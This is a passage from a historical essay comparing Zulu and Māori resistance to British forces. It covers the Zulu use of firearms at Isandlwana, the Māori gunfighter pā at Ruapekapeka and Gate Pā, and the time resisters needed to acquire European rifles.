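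Cetshwayo employed Sotho gunsmiths and stored powder and lead in homesteads on broken ground. He tried to keep firearms a royal monopoly but failed. Laband thinks only a few hundred men, mostly hunters and people in the gun trade, knew how to use modern rifles well. The others had little training and did not understand the sights. Most used a gun like a throwing spear, firing it from a distance and dropping it before they charged with the stabbing spear. The gap in firepower between the two sides in the field was therefore far larger than at Adwa.

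### Why the Zulu kept their old tactics

Guy argued that the Zulu never adapted their strategy or tactics to make good use of firearms, and asked why they did not fight a long guerrilla war. The question is fair because their neighbours, the Pedi and the Sotho, had learned to fight with guns and horses by the 1870s.

Laband's answer is partly that the soldiers were also needed as farmers, and that their families and cattle could not have lived for long in caves and forests while the British burned their homes. The Zulu also had less recent experience of European firepower than their neighbours. They had last fought white opponents in 1838, before almost anyone in the younger regiments was born.

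Memories of 1838 also encouraged the Zulu to attack. That year they beat the Boers, settlers of mainly Dutch descent, in the open, but lost terribly when the Boers fought from behind a laager, a defensive ring of wagons. Cetshwayo therefore forbade his generals to attack any fortified position. He told them to go around it and draw the enemy out by threatening their supplies.

The plan was sensible but hard for Cetshwayo's army to carry out. The men brought food for only a few days, and after a battle they went home for purification ceremonies, rest and a share of the booty. Menelik's depots could keep an army in the field for months, but Cetshwayo had to reassemble his army after each battle.

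### The camp below the mountain

Chelmsford's column camped below Isandlwana, a steep, isolated hill about ten miles inside the kingdom. His own regulations called for trenches or a laager, but he ordered neither because the ground was stony, the wagons had to fetch supplies and he expected to move on soon.

Early on 22 January Chelmsford took more than half the column to look for a Zulu force to the south-east. He left Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Pulleine in command of the camp and sent for Colonel Anthony Durnford, who arrived later that morning with about 500 more men. Durnford outranked Pulleine but soon rode out to the east, apparently to help Chelmsford, and sent two mounted troops to search the hills to the north.

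The main Zulu army, 20,000 to 25,000 strong, was hidden in a valley about six miles from the camp. It had probably meant to wait another day, because the new moon made the 22nd unlucky. But when Durnford's scouts found it and opened fire, one regiment attacked and the others followed.

The Zulu used their traditional formation. The centre, or "chest", advanced on the camp while two "horns" ran out to the sides to surround it, and the "loins" stayed in reserve. Pulleine sent his companies far forward to meet the attack. Their fire pinned down the chest, even though the British soldiers stood four to ten paces apart. To the east, Durnford's men held back the left horn for a time from a watercourse, then retreated as it moved around them. The British infantry also had to retreat, and as they did, the Zulu rushed in, broke up the companies and killed most of the men in small groups around the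 camp.

Estimates of the dead on the British side range from about 1,200 to 1,357, including several hundred African soldiers. The number of Zulu dead is much less certain. The Heritage Portal (2023) notes that British estimates rose from 1,000 to 2,000 and then 3,000, partly because a higher figure made the defeat look more honourable.

On the highest estimate, the Zulu outnumbered the camp's defenders by about fourteen to one, roughly twice the ratio at Adwa. But perhaps only 10,000 to 15,000 of them fought, which would make the ratio between six and eight to one.

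### Did the British run out of ammunition?

The best-known explanation of the defeat, that the soldiers ran out of cartridges because nobody could open the ammunition boxes in time, became prominent well after the battle. In *The Many Battles of Isandlwana*, Thompson traces the claim of a supply failure to a regimental history of 1892. Donald Morris's popular book of 1965 spread the story about the boxes. The same year, David Jackson re-examined the sources and found reliable evidence of a shortage only among Durnford's mounted men, who did not know where their wagons were. Most historians now accept his view.

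The ammunition boxes were easy to open. A single screw held the sliding lid, and in an emergency a soldier could break the box against a rock. Captain Essex, who survived, recalled that the first companies to fight ran low on cartridges and that he arranged for more. Another survivor, Lieutenant Smith-Dorrien, described sending packets of cartridges to the firing line.

Machanik (1979) gives a better version of the argument in *Firepower and Firearms in the Zulu War of 1879*. He agrees that the ammunition boxes were not the problem and blames distance, since one company was 1,800 yards from its ammunition wagon. He also believes that most men had hurried out from lunch with only 40 to 50 rounds each instead of the regulation 70.

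Distance must have slowed the supply of ammunition, but British soldiers fired more slowly than this argument requires. Knight's *Old Steady Shots* shows that officers wanted slow, controlled fire, partly so that the smoke could clear. At two rounds a minute, which Knight thinks realistic at long range, 50 rounds would last 25 minutes of continuous firing and 70 would last 35. Companies also stopped firing when the Zulu took cover. At the later battle of Kambula, the infantry faced a comparable attack and fired an average of 33 rounds each in four hours. A general shortage therefore seems unlikely to have caused the line to collapse. But once the Zulu were in the camp, resupply became impossible, and many of the last groups of soldiers probably did run out.

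Even a full supply of ammunition might not have saved the British line. Knight estimates that it took 30 to 40 shots to kill one Zulu soldier during the war. At that rate, if the roughly 600 men of the 24th Regiment in the firing line had each fired all 70 of their rounds, their 42,000 shots would have killed between 1,050 and 1,400 men, no more than 7 per cent of an army of 20,000. Rifle fire usually stopped an attack by frightening and disorganising the attackers long before it killed most of them. At Isandlwana the Zulu were fresh and confident, and enough of them kept advancing to overwhelm the line.

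### The extended line and the Zulu commanders

The overextended line is a more convincing explanation. Thompson finds that no two authors since 1965 place all the units in the same positions. The official history of 1881 blamed African soldiers of the Natal Native Contingent for running away and leaving a gap in the centre. Jackson argued that they were not in the centre. Thompson, who has written a book about the contingent, puts them back in the centre but thinks the gap opened only as the whole line retreated. These accounts agree that the front was too wide for the number of men and that the Zulu were getting around it.

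Chelmsford's staff blamed Durnford, claiming that he had orders to take command of the camp, but a copy of the order later found on the battlefield only instructed him to march there. Pulleine was responsible for sending out the infantry, but his formation resembled the one Chelmsford had recommended for fighting in the open. Chelmsford bears the main responsibility because he left the camp unfortified and divided his army with a large enemy force nearby. He chose to divide it, unlike Baratieri, whose brigades separated largely by accident.

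Writers disagree about how much credit the Zulu commanders, Ntshingwayo and Mavumengwana, deserve. Some think they deliberately lured Chelmsford away. *Zulu Victory* (2002), by Ron Lock and Peter Quantrill, goes furthest, presenting Ntshingwayo as a great general who planned the battle and controlled it throughout. Thompson objects that Lock infers a plan from the result and sometimes cites no evidence for what Ntshingwayo thought or ordered. When the British deported Cetshwayo after the war, Zulu chiefs themselves told them, "You gave us the battle that day", explaining that Chelmsford had scattered his men.

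The commanders deserve credit for bringing more than 20,000 men so close to the camp unseen. They probably lost control of much of the army when the fighting began, but kept control of the reserve. Ntshingwayo later sent a chief to get the stalled centre moving again. The regiments carried out a difficult encirclement with few orders, which suggests they were well trained and had good junior leaders.

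Archaeology has added little to this so far. *Digging up history* (Kirk, 2000) covers the first days of an excavation led by Tony Pollard of the University of Glasgow. The team found cartridge cases suggesting that British soldiers had retreated into the camp from positions further out. This fits the idea of a line that fell back, but not Morris's or anyone else's exact map. Treasure hunters had been removing objects from the site for over a century. Thompson wrote some years later that the excavations had not substantially changed the account from written evidence.

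### What happened to the captured rifles

The dead included about 700 British regulars, so the Zulu probably captured at least that many Martini-Henrys. Osprey Publishing's *Visiting the battlefield at Isandlwana* says they also took about 400,000 rounds. If they had 1,000 rifles of this type, that was 400 rounds for each, an unusually large supply for a resister and more than four times what Menelik's documented imports provided per rifle in 1889.

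That afternoon 3,000 to 4,000 Zulu crossed into Natal, against Cetshwayo's orders, and attacked the supply post at Rorke's Drift. About 140 British soldiers, 36 of them hospital patients, held it through the night. They fought behind a breast-high wall of maize bags, biscuit boxes and wagons, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The British lost 17 men and buried 351 Zulu.

Machanik claims many of the attackers had rifles from Isandlwana. Frank Bourne, a sergeant at Rorke's Drift, also believed this and thought gunfire had caused all the British casualties. Both are probably wrong. The attackers came from the Zulu reserve, which had taken little part in the fight for the camp and had much less chance to loot it. The Heritage Portal counts eight of the British dead as stabbed and four as shot, although ten of the thirteen wounded had gunshot wounds. The Zulu fire was heavy but badly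 aimed, and it could have come from the kingdom's older guns.

The Zulu used captured rifles in later battles. When a British company charged out of its defences at Kambula in March, Zulu marksmen, some with Martini-Henrys from Isandlwana, hit it from the side and helped drive it back. But the rifles did not change how the army as a whole fought. Perhaps one Zulu soldier in twenty or thirty had one, and most of these men had no training with it. Individual soldiers also took their captured rifles home, so nobody formed a rifle regiment. The Zulu captured two cannon too but never used them, according to Hall's *Artillery in the Zulu War* (1979). The difficulty was turning captured weapons into fighting strength, and the Zulu had only a few months to do it.

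### Kambula, Gingindlovu and Ulundi

Isandlwana shows that a worse-armed side can win a battle through numbers, manoeuvre and its opponent's mistakes. After the defeat, Chelmsford's invasion collapsed and he had to wait for reinforcements. The Zulu won smaller victories at Ntombe and Hlobane in March, which Laband again attributes mainly to British overconfidence or incompetence. Winning this way became harder once the British stopped making the same mistakes, and the Zulu lost all three of the large battles that followed.

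The table compares these battles with Rorke's Drift. The firing figures come from Knight and The Heritage Portal. The last column includes some men killed by cannon or cavalry among the infantry's kills, so the true number of shots per death was higher.

| Battle (1879) | British position | Average rounds fired per man | Shots per Zulu killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rorke's Drift, 22–23 January | Barricades and buildings | 140–200 overnight | 33–80 |
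| Kambula, 29 March | Wagon laager and earth fort | 33 in four hours | 20 |
| Gingindlovu, 2 April | Wagon laager with a trench | Under 7 in the 60th Rifles | 60–80 |
| Ulundi, 4 July | Hollow square in the open | 10 in half an hour | Unknown |

A closed formation had no open flank for the horns to turn. The men stood close together, so attackers from any side met dense fire, and officers could easily control the shooting and hand out ammunition. The Zulu had run through gaps between companies at Isandlwana, but in these battles they had to cross open ground under fire from rifles, cannon and, at Gingindlovu and Ulundi, early machine-guns, and then break through a wall of wagons or bayonets.

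The British soldiers who won at Gingindlovu were no better shots than those who had lost at Isandlwana. The men of the 24th at Isandlwana were experienced, while many of the reinforcements had never fired a live round before they sailed. At Gingindlovu, John Dunn, who had now joined the British, saw them firing wildly without adjusting their sights as the Zulu came closer. The recruits had the same rifle as the 24th, but they fought from behind a trench and wagons instead of in an open line.

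The Zulu sometimes made the British task easier. At Kambula, Cetshwayo's orders again forbade an attack on a fortified camp, but one regiment wanted to distinguish itself and attacked early. Mehlokazulu, one of its officers, later said they had disobeyed orders at Isandlwana and succeeded, then disobeyed them again at Kambula. Up to 2,000 Zulu died there. Knight finds that men became less willing to face British fire as the war's losses became clear, and some attackers at Ulundi hung back.

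Laband points out that even perfect obedience might not have been enough. On the same day as Isandlwana, the Zulu ambushed the British coastal column on the march at Nyezane. The British closed up and beat them without fortifications, so catching the enemy in the open did not guarantee victory.

Ulundi ended organised resistance, but British accounts exaggerated how decisive it was. Chelmsford lacked the supplies to stay there, and Sir Garnet Wolseley, who replaced him, thought a pursuit might have made the victory final. Guy notes that it suited Wolseley in July to treat the war as almost over, because his instructions were to end it quickly. British troops captured Cetshwayo in August, and Wolseley divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs under British authority.

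Cetshwayo and Menelik both hoped that a great victory would force a European power to negotiate. Menelik's army was much better armed for a second battle than Cetshwayo's, but he never had to fight one. Britain was richer than Italy and more determined to restore its authority after a defeat, so politics in London and Rome, as well as rifles, probably contributed to the different outcomes.

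## Māori fortifications as an answer to British artillery

After Isandlwana, the British beat the Zulu mostly by letting them attack positions protected by wagons and earthworks. A generation earlier, Māori had used fortifications to gain the same advantage over the British in New Zealand. Māori could buy muskets but could not compete in artillery, so they built forts where a garrison could survive a bombardment and then shoot the infantry who followed it. These forts were a counter-technology, a way to neutralize an opponent's weapon without having a similar one.

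### Potatoes, pigs and muskets

Māori lived in many independent tribes that often fought one another. One of the first battles in which Māori used muskets took place at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808. Ngāpuhi, a people of the far north, had a few muskets but lost to Ngāti Whātua, who ambushed them with traditional weapons. Keane explains in *Musket wars* that the first guns were often old and poor, and that their owners had too little powder to practise. The guns frightened opponents more than they harmed them.

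Māori bought better weapons largely with potatoes. Ritual required men to grow the traditional crop, kūmara (sweet potato), so they could fight only in the summer. Europeans had introduced potatoes, which women and slaves could grow and which yielded more food per hectare. Men then had more time to fight, and the surplus fed war parties and bought guns. In 1820 a single musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs. Raiders put their captives to work in the potato fields, so conquest helped pay for guns, as it did for Menelik.

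Ngāpuhi gained an early advantage because European ships preferred to call at the Bay of Islands, on the Ngāpuhi coast. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) describes their hold on the early trade as a near monopoly. In 1821 the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika returned from Sydney with hundreds of muskets. By the end of 1823 he had defeated peoples around Auckland, Thames, the Waikato and Rotorua.

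The lead in muskets lasted about a decade. Hepburn-Roper uses Sydney shipping records to count over 18,000 muskets exported to New Zealand in the 1830s, most of them made in Birmingham. With perhaps 70,000 Māori in the mid-1840s, that was about one musket for every four people, or roughly one for each grown man. Matthew Wright, a historian quoted in *Musket wars wright and ballara* (2009), writes that most warriors had a flintlock by the 1830s, and some had a double-barrelled shotgun. Raiding became much harder. A Ngāpuhi force that invaded the Waikato in 1832 had to retreat, and Ngāti Toa, who had conquered much of the South Island, made less progress once their opponents there had muskets too. Once a tribe had enough guns, it could stop buying them in large numbers and its economy could return to normal.

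About 20,000 people may have died in these wars or as a result of them. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, the historian Angela Ballara argues that the fighting was about custom and old scores and would have happened without muskets. She may be right about why the wars began, but Hongi's victories are hard to explain without his guns. Those who obtained muskets late, or never, suffered for it. In 1835 two tribes from the mainland invaded the Chatham Islands and conquered the Moriori, who were pacifists.

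### How a gunfighter pā worked

A pā is a Māori fortified position. Older pā usually stood on terraced hills behind earth banks and wooden stakes, and defenders fought from towers. Towers exposed defenders to musket fire, so during the Musket Wars builders developed the gunfighter pā, where defenders fought from below ground level.

Keane describes two stockades. The outer one was only a screen to delay a charging enemy close to the defenders' guns. The defenders fired through the inner one from a trench behind it, with most of their bodies below ground. Builders later angled parts of the line so that men could also shoot along the face of the stockade at anyone who reached it. Bundles of green flax deadened incoming shot.

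In 1845 the Ngāpuhi chief Te Ruki Kawiti made further changes to protect his men from artillery. They dug *rua*, underground shelters roofed with timber and earth. According to Cliffipedia's *Battle of Ruapekapeka*, these were shaped like buried gourds, with a narrow entrance at the top and room for 15 to 20 people below. Trenches connected the parts of the fort so that men could move under fire. The shelters worked because gunners had to stop firing when their own infantry got close, which gave the garrison a few minutes to reach the firing trench.

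Kawiti also chose sites that he could abandon without serious loss. His pā at Ruapekapeka, "the bat's nest", stood on a forested ridge about 10 kilometres beyond the reach of naval guns. It protected no village and controlled no important route. Engineering New Zealand's *Ruapekapeka Pa* explains that the aim was to draw the British into battle on difficult ground. The attackers had to haul heavy guns through the bush, and the garrison could leave once they had done so.

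These forts took a lot of work, but much less than a European fortress. At Ruapekapeka the palisade was made of hardwood trunks seven metres long, sunk almost three metres into the ground. Kawiti built the pā in the second half of 1845, within six months of his previous battle. Simpler pā took between two days and about two weeks to build. Over time Māori relied less on timber and more on earth. The Department of Conservation's *Fortifications of the New Zealand Wars* notes that earthworks took less time and labour, and that their low profile gave gunners a smaller target. By 1860 Māori in Taranaki, on the west coast, had built a pā with no stockade at all.

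### Ruapekapeka and Gate Pā

Britain annexed New Zealand in 1840, the year it signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs. Hōne Heke, another Ngāpuhi leader, soon came to resent British rule, and between July 1844 and March 1845 he had the British flagstaff at Kororāreka cut down four times. Kawiti joined him in the war that followed. Other Ngāpuhi, under Tāmati Wāka Nene, fought on the British side.

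In July 1845 Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Despard attacked Kawiti's new pā at Ōhaeawai, held by some 250 men, with about 630 British troops and 250 Māori allies. Despard shelled the fort and then ordered an assault. The defenders held their fire until the attackers were within 20 metres, and Auckland Museum puts the British loss at 40 dead and 70 wounded in a few minutes. The defenders lost about ten men killed or wounded. British infantry still carried smoothbore muskets, so the small arms the two sides used differed little. Despard's advantage was his cannon, but the shelling had failed to clear the trenches.

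Despard was more patient at Ruapekapeka. He brought nearly 1,200 soldiers, sailors and marines and 450 Māori allies against about 500 defenders. His guns included two 32-pounders, an 18-pounder, several howitzers and rockets, and they shelled the pā on and off for about two weeks. The heaviest bombardment came on 10 January 1846, and by the next morning it had breached the palisade. His men walked in and found the fort almost empty. The British had 13 killed and about 30 wounded, and the defenders had about 30 killed and wounded.

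An old story explains the garrison's absence by saying the men were outside observing the Sabbath. NZHistory's *Ruapekapeka* considers it more likely that they left to lure the British into the forest, to protect the evacuation of their wounded, or to stop wasting time there. NZHistory also has a dramatised account in which Heke urges Kawiti to retreat into the bush, where the British could not bring their big guns. A planned withdrawal fits the choice of site, although the breaches probably decided the timing.

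The largest test of the design came eighteen years later, in 1864. The colonial government had invaded the Waikato in July 1863. The region was the centre of the Kīngitanga, a movement of tribes that had chosen a Māori king. In January 1864 British troops landed at Tauranga, on the east coast, to stop men, food and weapons from reaching the Waikato. Tauranga Māori challenged them to fight and in April built a pā on the ridge of Pukehinahina, five kilometres from the British camp. The British called it Gate Pā. Its designer, Pene Taka Tuaia, had fought in the war of 1845–46 and seen Kawiti's forts. According to *Pukehinahina (Gate Pā), 29 April 1864* (2025), an article by the historian Vincent O'Malley in Unsettling, the builders started on 16 April, thirteen days before the battle.

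About 230 Māori faced nearly 1,700 men under Lieutenant-General Duncan Cameron. His artillery, which included modern rifled breech-loading guns, fired from first light until late afternoon on 29 April. O'Malley thinks this was perhaps the heaviest bombardment ever on New Zealand soil. The guns were 350 to 800 yards from a target of less than 3,000 square yards, and they faced no Māori cannon fire.

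At about four o'clock, with no sign of life in the pā, Cameron sent in 300 soldiers and sailors. *Battle of Gate Pā* mentions another 300 who followed as a reserve. The first men entered easily. Then the defenders opened fire from hidden positions almost under their feet, and the survivors ran back into the reinforcements. The British lost 31 killed, ten of them officers, and 80 wounded. O'Malley calculates these casualties as more than a third of the storming party, but some were probably from the reserve. Between 19 and 32 Māori died and about 25 were wounded. The garrison slipped away that night.

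At such short range the defenders hardly needed modern rifles. *Soldiers, Scouts and Spies* (Massey University Press) reproduces a drawing by a British officer, Lieutenant Robley, that shows one defender with a shotgun, a hatchet and a cartridge case.

Historians disagree about whether the defenders had planned to let the British in. James Belich, whose work has dominated debate about these wars since the 1980s, thinks they had, as a trap. Buddy Mikaere and Cliff Simons, in a book on the battle, think it was unplanned. O'Malley points out that Hori Ngatai, who fought there, recalled their leader, Rawiri Puhirake, ordering them to hold fire until he gave a signal. Ngatai's account supports the idea of a planned ambush, but it does not show that Puhirake expected the storming party to get inside.

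### Te Ranga

Seven weeks later, on 21 June, the British found Tauranga Māori digging in again at Te Ranga, a few kilometres further inland. This time the British attacked while the defenders had trenches but no finished pā, and reached them with bayonets. SunLive's *The battle that made Tauranga* cites the historian James Cowan for about 13 British dead, 39 wounded and 120 Māori dead. O'Malley puts the Māori dead at as many as 200. Puhirake was among the dead. Most of the survivors soon surrendered and handed in their weapons.

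Many of the same people fought in both battles, with much the same guns, but at Te Ranga they had much less protection. Two weeks of digging had made a very large difference. A commander who scouted well and moved quickly could therefore attack before the defences were finished, as Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Greer did at Te Ranga.

### Did Māori invent trench warfare?

In *The New Zealand Wars and the Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict* (1986), Belich argued that Māori had developed an effective answer to modern artillery and that British writers had obscured it. According to GWonline's summary of the book, the "modern pā" he describes was a trench-and-bunker system that Europe did not match in sophistication until 1915. In Belich's view, Māori won the war of 1845–46, fought the British to a stalemate in Taranaki in 1860–61, and lost in the Waikato only to an army of 18,000.

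Belich blamed Victorian ideas about race for the distortion. In *The Victorian Interpretation of Racial Conflict*, a review of the book, Adams (1991) summarizes his argument that British writers could praise Māori as brave and chivalrous but assumed that "savages" lacked the higher mental faculties. They therefore blamed British defeats on bad leadership, difficult terrain, cowardice or overwhelming numbers of Māori. Sinclair (1989), in another review, adds that the British consistently exaggerated how many Māori they had fought and killed. He cites an army doctor who wrote that Māori could produce "not one good example of invention".

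Sinclair admired the book but objected that some of this was not new. Cowan had stressed the shelters and earthworks in his official history, *The New Zealand wars* (1922–23), and explains in its preface that he tracked down veterans on both sides. Te Ara's *Drawings from The New Zealand wars by James Cowan* (2013) also notes his admiration for Māori fortification. The charge that later accounts hid Māori skill therefore fits Victorian writers well but is too broad for the twentieth century.

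In a 1998 television series, Belich credited Māori with inventing trench warfare, which caused far more argument. The pseudonymous blogger colinxy (2026), in *Did Maori Invent Trench Warfare*, gives the usual objection that European armies had dug approach trenches and gun positions at sieges for centuries. This is correct and rules out the broad claim. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim about earth forts in which a small garrison could live through days of shelling, because such forts differ from trenches dug to approach a fortress. British engineers surveyed Ruapekapeka twice and made a scale model of it. Engineering New Zealand says this knowledge influenced the trenches of the Crimean War and the First World War, but a model does not show that anyone copied the fort's design, and European engineers had plenty of experience of their own.

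Writers also disagree about where the design came from. NZHistory reports a theory by the conservator Fergus Clunie, based on an 1877 footnote that credits the lines of the pā to "Tapara", a man from the East Indies who lived among Māori. Clunie speculates that Tapara had learned fortification from the East India Company. Simons, a former army officer, has also suggested that Europeans may have helped. O'Malley (2019), reviewing Simons's *Soldiers, Scouts and Spies*, replies that nineteenth-century British officers made the same allegation because they refused to believe that Māori could have built such forts.

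Ngā Taonga's *The Battle of Ruapekapeka* says that nobody knows for certain what inspired Kawiti's bunkers, but that some historians trace them to the Musket Wars. This is the most likely origin, because Māori already put their firing line in a trench behind a stockade, and a roofed pit was a fairly small step from there. A single footnote written three decades later is weak evidence for a different origin.

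Critics also question whether the forts achieved as much as Belich claims. Wright argues that Despard's guns forced Kawiti out of Ōhaeawai, whereas Belich says he chose to leave. Hilliard, in *Wrighting it*, is wary of Wright's account because it relies on a speech by Kawiti that Cowan reported some 75 years after the event. Wright is more convincing about the end of the war. He observes that Nene's men stood between Heke and his main sources of supply, and that the British and Nene could have gone on fighting while Heke and Kawiti could not.

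Te Ara's *The end of the war* presents Belich's view that Ruapekapeka was a strategic defeat for the British, because the peace gave Heke much of what he had fought for. Simons disagrees, noting that the government later placed its settlements of military pensioners to face the Waikato, apparently because it no longer considered the north a threat. O'Malley answers that officials had first planned such a settlement in the Bay of Islands but dropped it after Heke effectively vetoed it. That suggests Heke kept real power in the north, even though he had been in no position to continue the war. The outcome seems closer to a draw, with losses on both sides, than to a victory for either.

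### Why the forts did not stop the conquest

Sinclair also defended an older judgement by the historian Anne Parsonson, that Māori had "no ultimate answer" to the rifle, the Armstrong gun, the sap and the redoubt. A sap is a trench that attackers dig towards a fort to avoid charging across open ground. The British used saps in Taranaki in 1860–61 and at Ōrākau in the Waikato in 1864. They also built redoubts, which are small earthwork forts, including a series of eight near Waitara. These methods were slow and required many men, which Britain had.

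British troop numbers peaked at over 11,000 in early 1864, and Belich puts the total mobilised for the Waikato campaign at 18,000. *Post-Colonialism and the Reinterpretation of New Zealand's Colonial Narrative* quotes him as saying that there were at most 60,000 Māori for most of the period, including women and children, so nearly one soldier was mobilised for every three Māori. In Ethiopia and Zululand the invaders were heavily outnumbered, whereas in New Zealand they usually had several times as many men as the garrison they attacked. A good pā could make up for odds of seven to one in an afternoon's battle, but it did not let Māori replace their dead or defend every other place the British might go.

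In a review of O'Malley's book *The Invasion of the Waikato*, Pugsley (2026) argues that the apparent delay in the first months of the war was mostly preparation. Cameron spent the winter of 1863 securing his supply lines, while the government recruited militia in Australia to guard them. In October an armoured paddle steamer, the *Pioneer*, arrived. With the steamer and his armoured barges, Cameron could take troops up the Waikato River past the strong Māori position at Meremere.

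The Kīngitanga relied on barrier pā, long lines of earthworks across a route. At Rangiriri, in November 1863, about 500 defenders faced some 1,400 British troops. Cameron planned to attack simultaneously from the front and from the river behind. The current delayed the boats, and the troops attacking from the front suffered heavy losses, but the landing party then overran the rear defences. About 180 defenders held out overnight in a small central redoubt and surrendered in the morning. O'Malley disputes that the surrender was unconditional, but the British had captured the position and much of its garrison.

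The strongest line was at Paterangi, where a group of pā covered every main road into the farmland further south. In February 1864 Cameron marched around it at night and attacked Rangiaowhia, a village whose crops and mills fed the Māori army. Pugsley defends the village as a legitimate military target. O'Malley stresses that it was open and undefended, and that its people, mostly women, children and old men, had believed they were safe there. They can both be right about the facts, since a village that fed an army could also be full of civilians. The defenders of Paterangi came out to fight and lost in the open at Hairini. They could not abandon their food, whereas Kawiti had been able to leave Ruapekapeka because there was nothing behind it to protect.

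| Battle | How the British attacked | Defenders' losses | British side's losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ōhaeawai, July 1845 | Frontal assault after shelling | About 10 killed or wounded | 40–47 killed, about 70 wounded |
| Ruapekapeka, January 1846 | Long bombardment, then entry into a nearly empty fort | About 30 killed and wounded | 21–23 killed, 45–50 wounded, including allies |
| Rangiriri, November 1863 | Front and rear, with river steamers | At least 36–48 killed, about 180 captured | 37–49 killed, about 87 wounded |
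| Gate Pā, April 1864 | Frontal assault after shelling | 19–32 killed, about 25 wounded | 31 killed, 80 wounded |
| Te Ranga, June 1864 | Charge before the works were finished | 120–200 killed | About 13 killed, 39 wounded |

The defenders had skilled fighters but could not keep them in the field continuously. O'Malley's book describes the Kīngitanga forces as essentially civilian and untrained. Pugsley objects that Māori had spent thirty or forty years learning to fight with and against firearms, and that many chiefs from the Musket Wars were still active. But even experienced fighters had to go home to plant and harvest, as Cetshwayo's soldiers did, while British regulars served all year. The Department of Conservation concludes that the great barrier pā of the Waikato took more manpower than Māori could sustain, and that the effort lasted only one spring and summer.

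Māori were also never united against the Crown. Nene's men had fought beside Despard, and in the 1860s the Arawa and other tribes helped the government or stayed neutral. According to Adams, Belich believes that these allies, known as kūpapa, often contributed as much to the final British success as the settlers' own forces did. He also suggests that their help gave Māori more political power after the wars than the Aboriginal peoples of Australia had.

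Settlers kept arriving. The Department of Conservation estimates there were about 60,000 Māori and 60,000 Europeans in 1858. By the end of the century, one in twenty New Zealanders was Māori.

The New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863 let the government confiscate land from any group it considered to be in rebellion, so it could make each advance permanent. At Tauranga, the government brought 290,000 acres under the Act, kept 50,000 outright and forced the sale of another 93,000. When some tribes resisted the surveyors in 1867, troops destroyed their villages and crops. In the Waikato, the government held the edge of the confiscated land with a line of forts for twenty years.

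## How long catching up took, and how often it preserved independence

The number of years between European armies adopting a weapon and resisters using it can be a misleading guide to how badly outgunned the resisters were. When Kawiti's men fought the British in 1845, many of them had flintlock muskets, a type that European armies had adopted well over a century earlier, around 1700. But the British infantry who attacked them also carried smoothbore muskets, so both sides could shoot about equally far.

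### Three measures of the gap

Calendar lag is the easiest measure to calculate. France adopted the Gras rifle in 1874, and Menelik's first documented purchase of Gras rifles was in 1892, a lag of 18 years. By the battle of Adwa, the design was 22 years old.

The fielded gap depends on which weapons the enemy brought. The basic design of the Italians' Vetterli-Vitali dated from 1870, four years before the Gras, so its only real advantage over the Gras was the magazine Italy added in 1887. Age is also only a rough guide to quality. Menelik's Remingtons were designed in the 1860s, but *Remington Rolling Blocks in the Horn of Africa* (1994) argues that European gunmakers of the time could not match the rifle's efficiency, and rates the Snider and the Prussian needle gun below it. The article appeared in a gun collectors' journal, which may partly explain its praise for the rifle.

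The third measure is the share of the army with the better weapon. At Adwa about 80,000 of Menelik's 100,000 men had rifles, mostly breech-loaders. A ruler with a few hundred excellent rifles would have had the same calendar lag as Menelik but a far weaker army.

The table applies the first two measures to seven wars. The lag is the time between a European army or navy first adopting the weapon and the resister having it in quantity. The dates for the Gras and the Kropatschek come from Forgotten Weapons' *1884 Kropatschek*. The Kropatschek was a French repeating rifle that the navy adopted in 1878 and the army adopted, in an improved version, in 1884. The Basotho entry is the least certain, because the Basotho had such a mix of guns.

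| Resister and war | Main firearms (year adopted in Europe) | Held in quantity | Calendar lag | Opponent's weapons | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Māori, 1845–46 | Flintlock musket (about 1700) | 1830s | About 130 years | Smoothbore musket, cannon | Close to a draw |
| Māori of the Waikato and Tauranga, 1863–64 | Muskets (about 1700) and shotguns | 1830s | About 130 years | Enfield (1853), Armstrong gun (1859) | Defeat and confiscation |
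| Zulu, 1879 | Percussion musket (about 1840) | By 1879 | Up to 40 years | Martini-Henry (1871) | Conquest |
| Basotho, 1880–81 | Muskets, rifled muzzle-loaders (about 1850), some breech-loaders | 1870s | 20 years or more for most guns | Snider (1866), Martini-Henry (1871) | Negotiated terms |
| Samori Touré, 1882–98 | Gras (1874), Kropatschek (1878) | 1891–92 | 13–18 years | Gras and Kropatschek, then Lebel (1886) from 1892 | Conquest |
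| Dahomey, 1892–94 | Chassepot (1866), Mauser (1871) and others | 1891–92 | 20–26 years | Lebel (1886) | Conquest |
| Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Remington (1867), Gras (1874) | 1876–92 | 10–20 years | Vetterli-Vitali (1870, magazine 1887) | Independence until 1936 |

Calendar lag explains little about who won. Samori, a West African ruler, had a lag much like Ethiopia's and still lost his empire. Ethiopia and Dahomey bought rifles of about the same age, but Ethiopia won and Dahomey lost. The fielded gap fits the outcomes better, because the resisters who did best in 1845 and 1896 faced infantry with guns much like their own.

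The share of soldiers with modern rifles also separates Ethiopia from the rest. Samori had about 6,000 for an army that had once numbered over 30,000, and Dahomey had about 2,000 for up to 12,000 soldiers, so about one man in six had one in each case. The Zulu had several thousand for the 29,000 men they mobilised. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, but there is an obvious reason for it. A few good rifles help in an ambush, while an army that has to win a pitched battle needs most of its men to be able to shoot.

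### Why some armies adopt new weapons sooner

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which a military innovation spreads depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. He calls this adoption-capacity theory.

Adopting a military technology takes money and organisational change. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether the technology also has commercial uses, which make it cheaper and easier to find. The organisational change needed depends on how far an army must alter its recruitment, training and way of fighting. Horowitz thinks an army will find this change easier if it is young, spends money on experiments, and defines its job by a goal, such as defending the frontier, instead of by a favourite method, such as the cavalry charge. Old organisations tend to have more people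 who can block a change.

An innovation that is expensive but requires little reorganisation should spread quickly among rich states. One that requires a lot of reorganisation should spread slowly, which gives the first army to master it a longer advantage. States that cannot adopt an innovation can look for an ally that has it, find a way to counter it, or stay out of the contest.

Horowitz tested the theory on battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, so applying it to second-hand rifles goes somewhat beyond his evidence. It still fits much of the table. A used breech-loader cost perhaps 20 to 40 francs and dealers sold it openly, so it should have spread widely, and it did. The Zulu army was built around one method, the spear charge, and changed it little to suit guns. Māori could not afford artillery and built forts to counter it.

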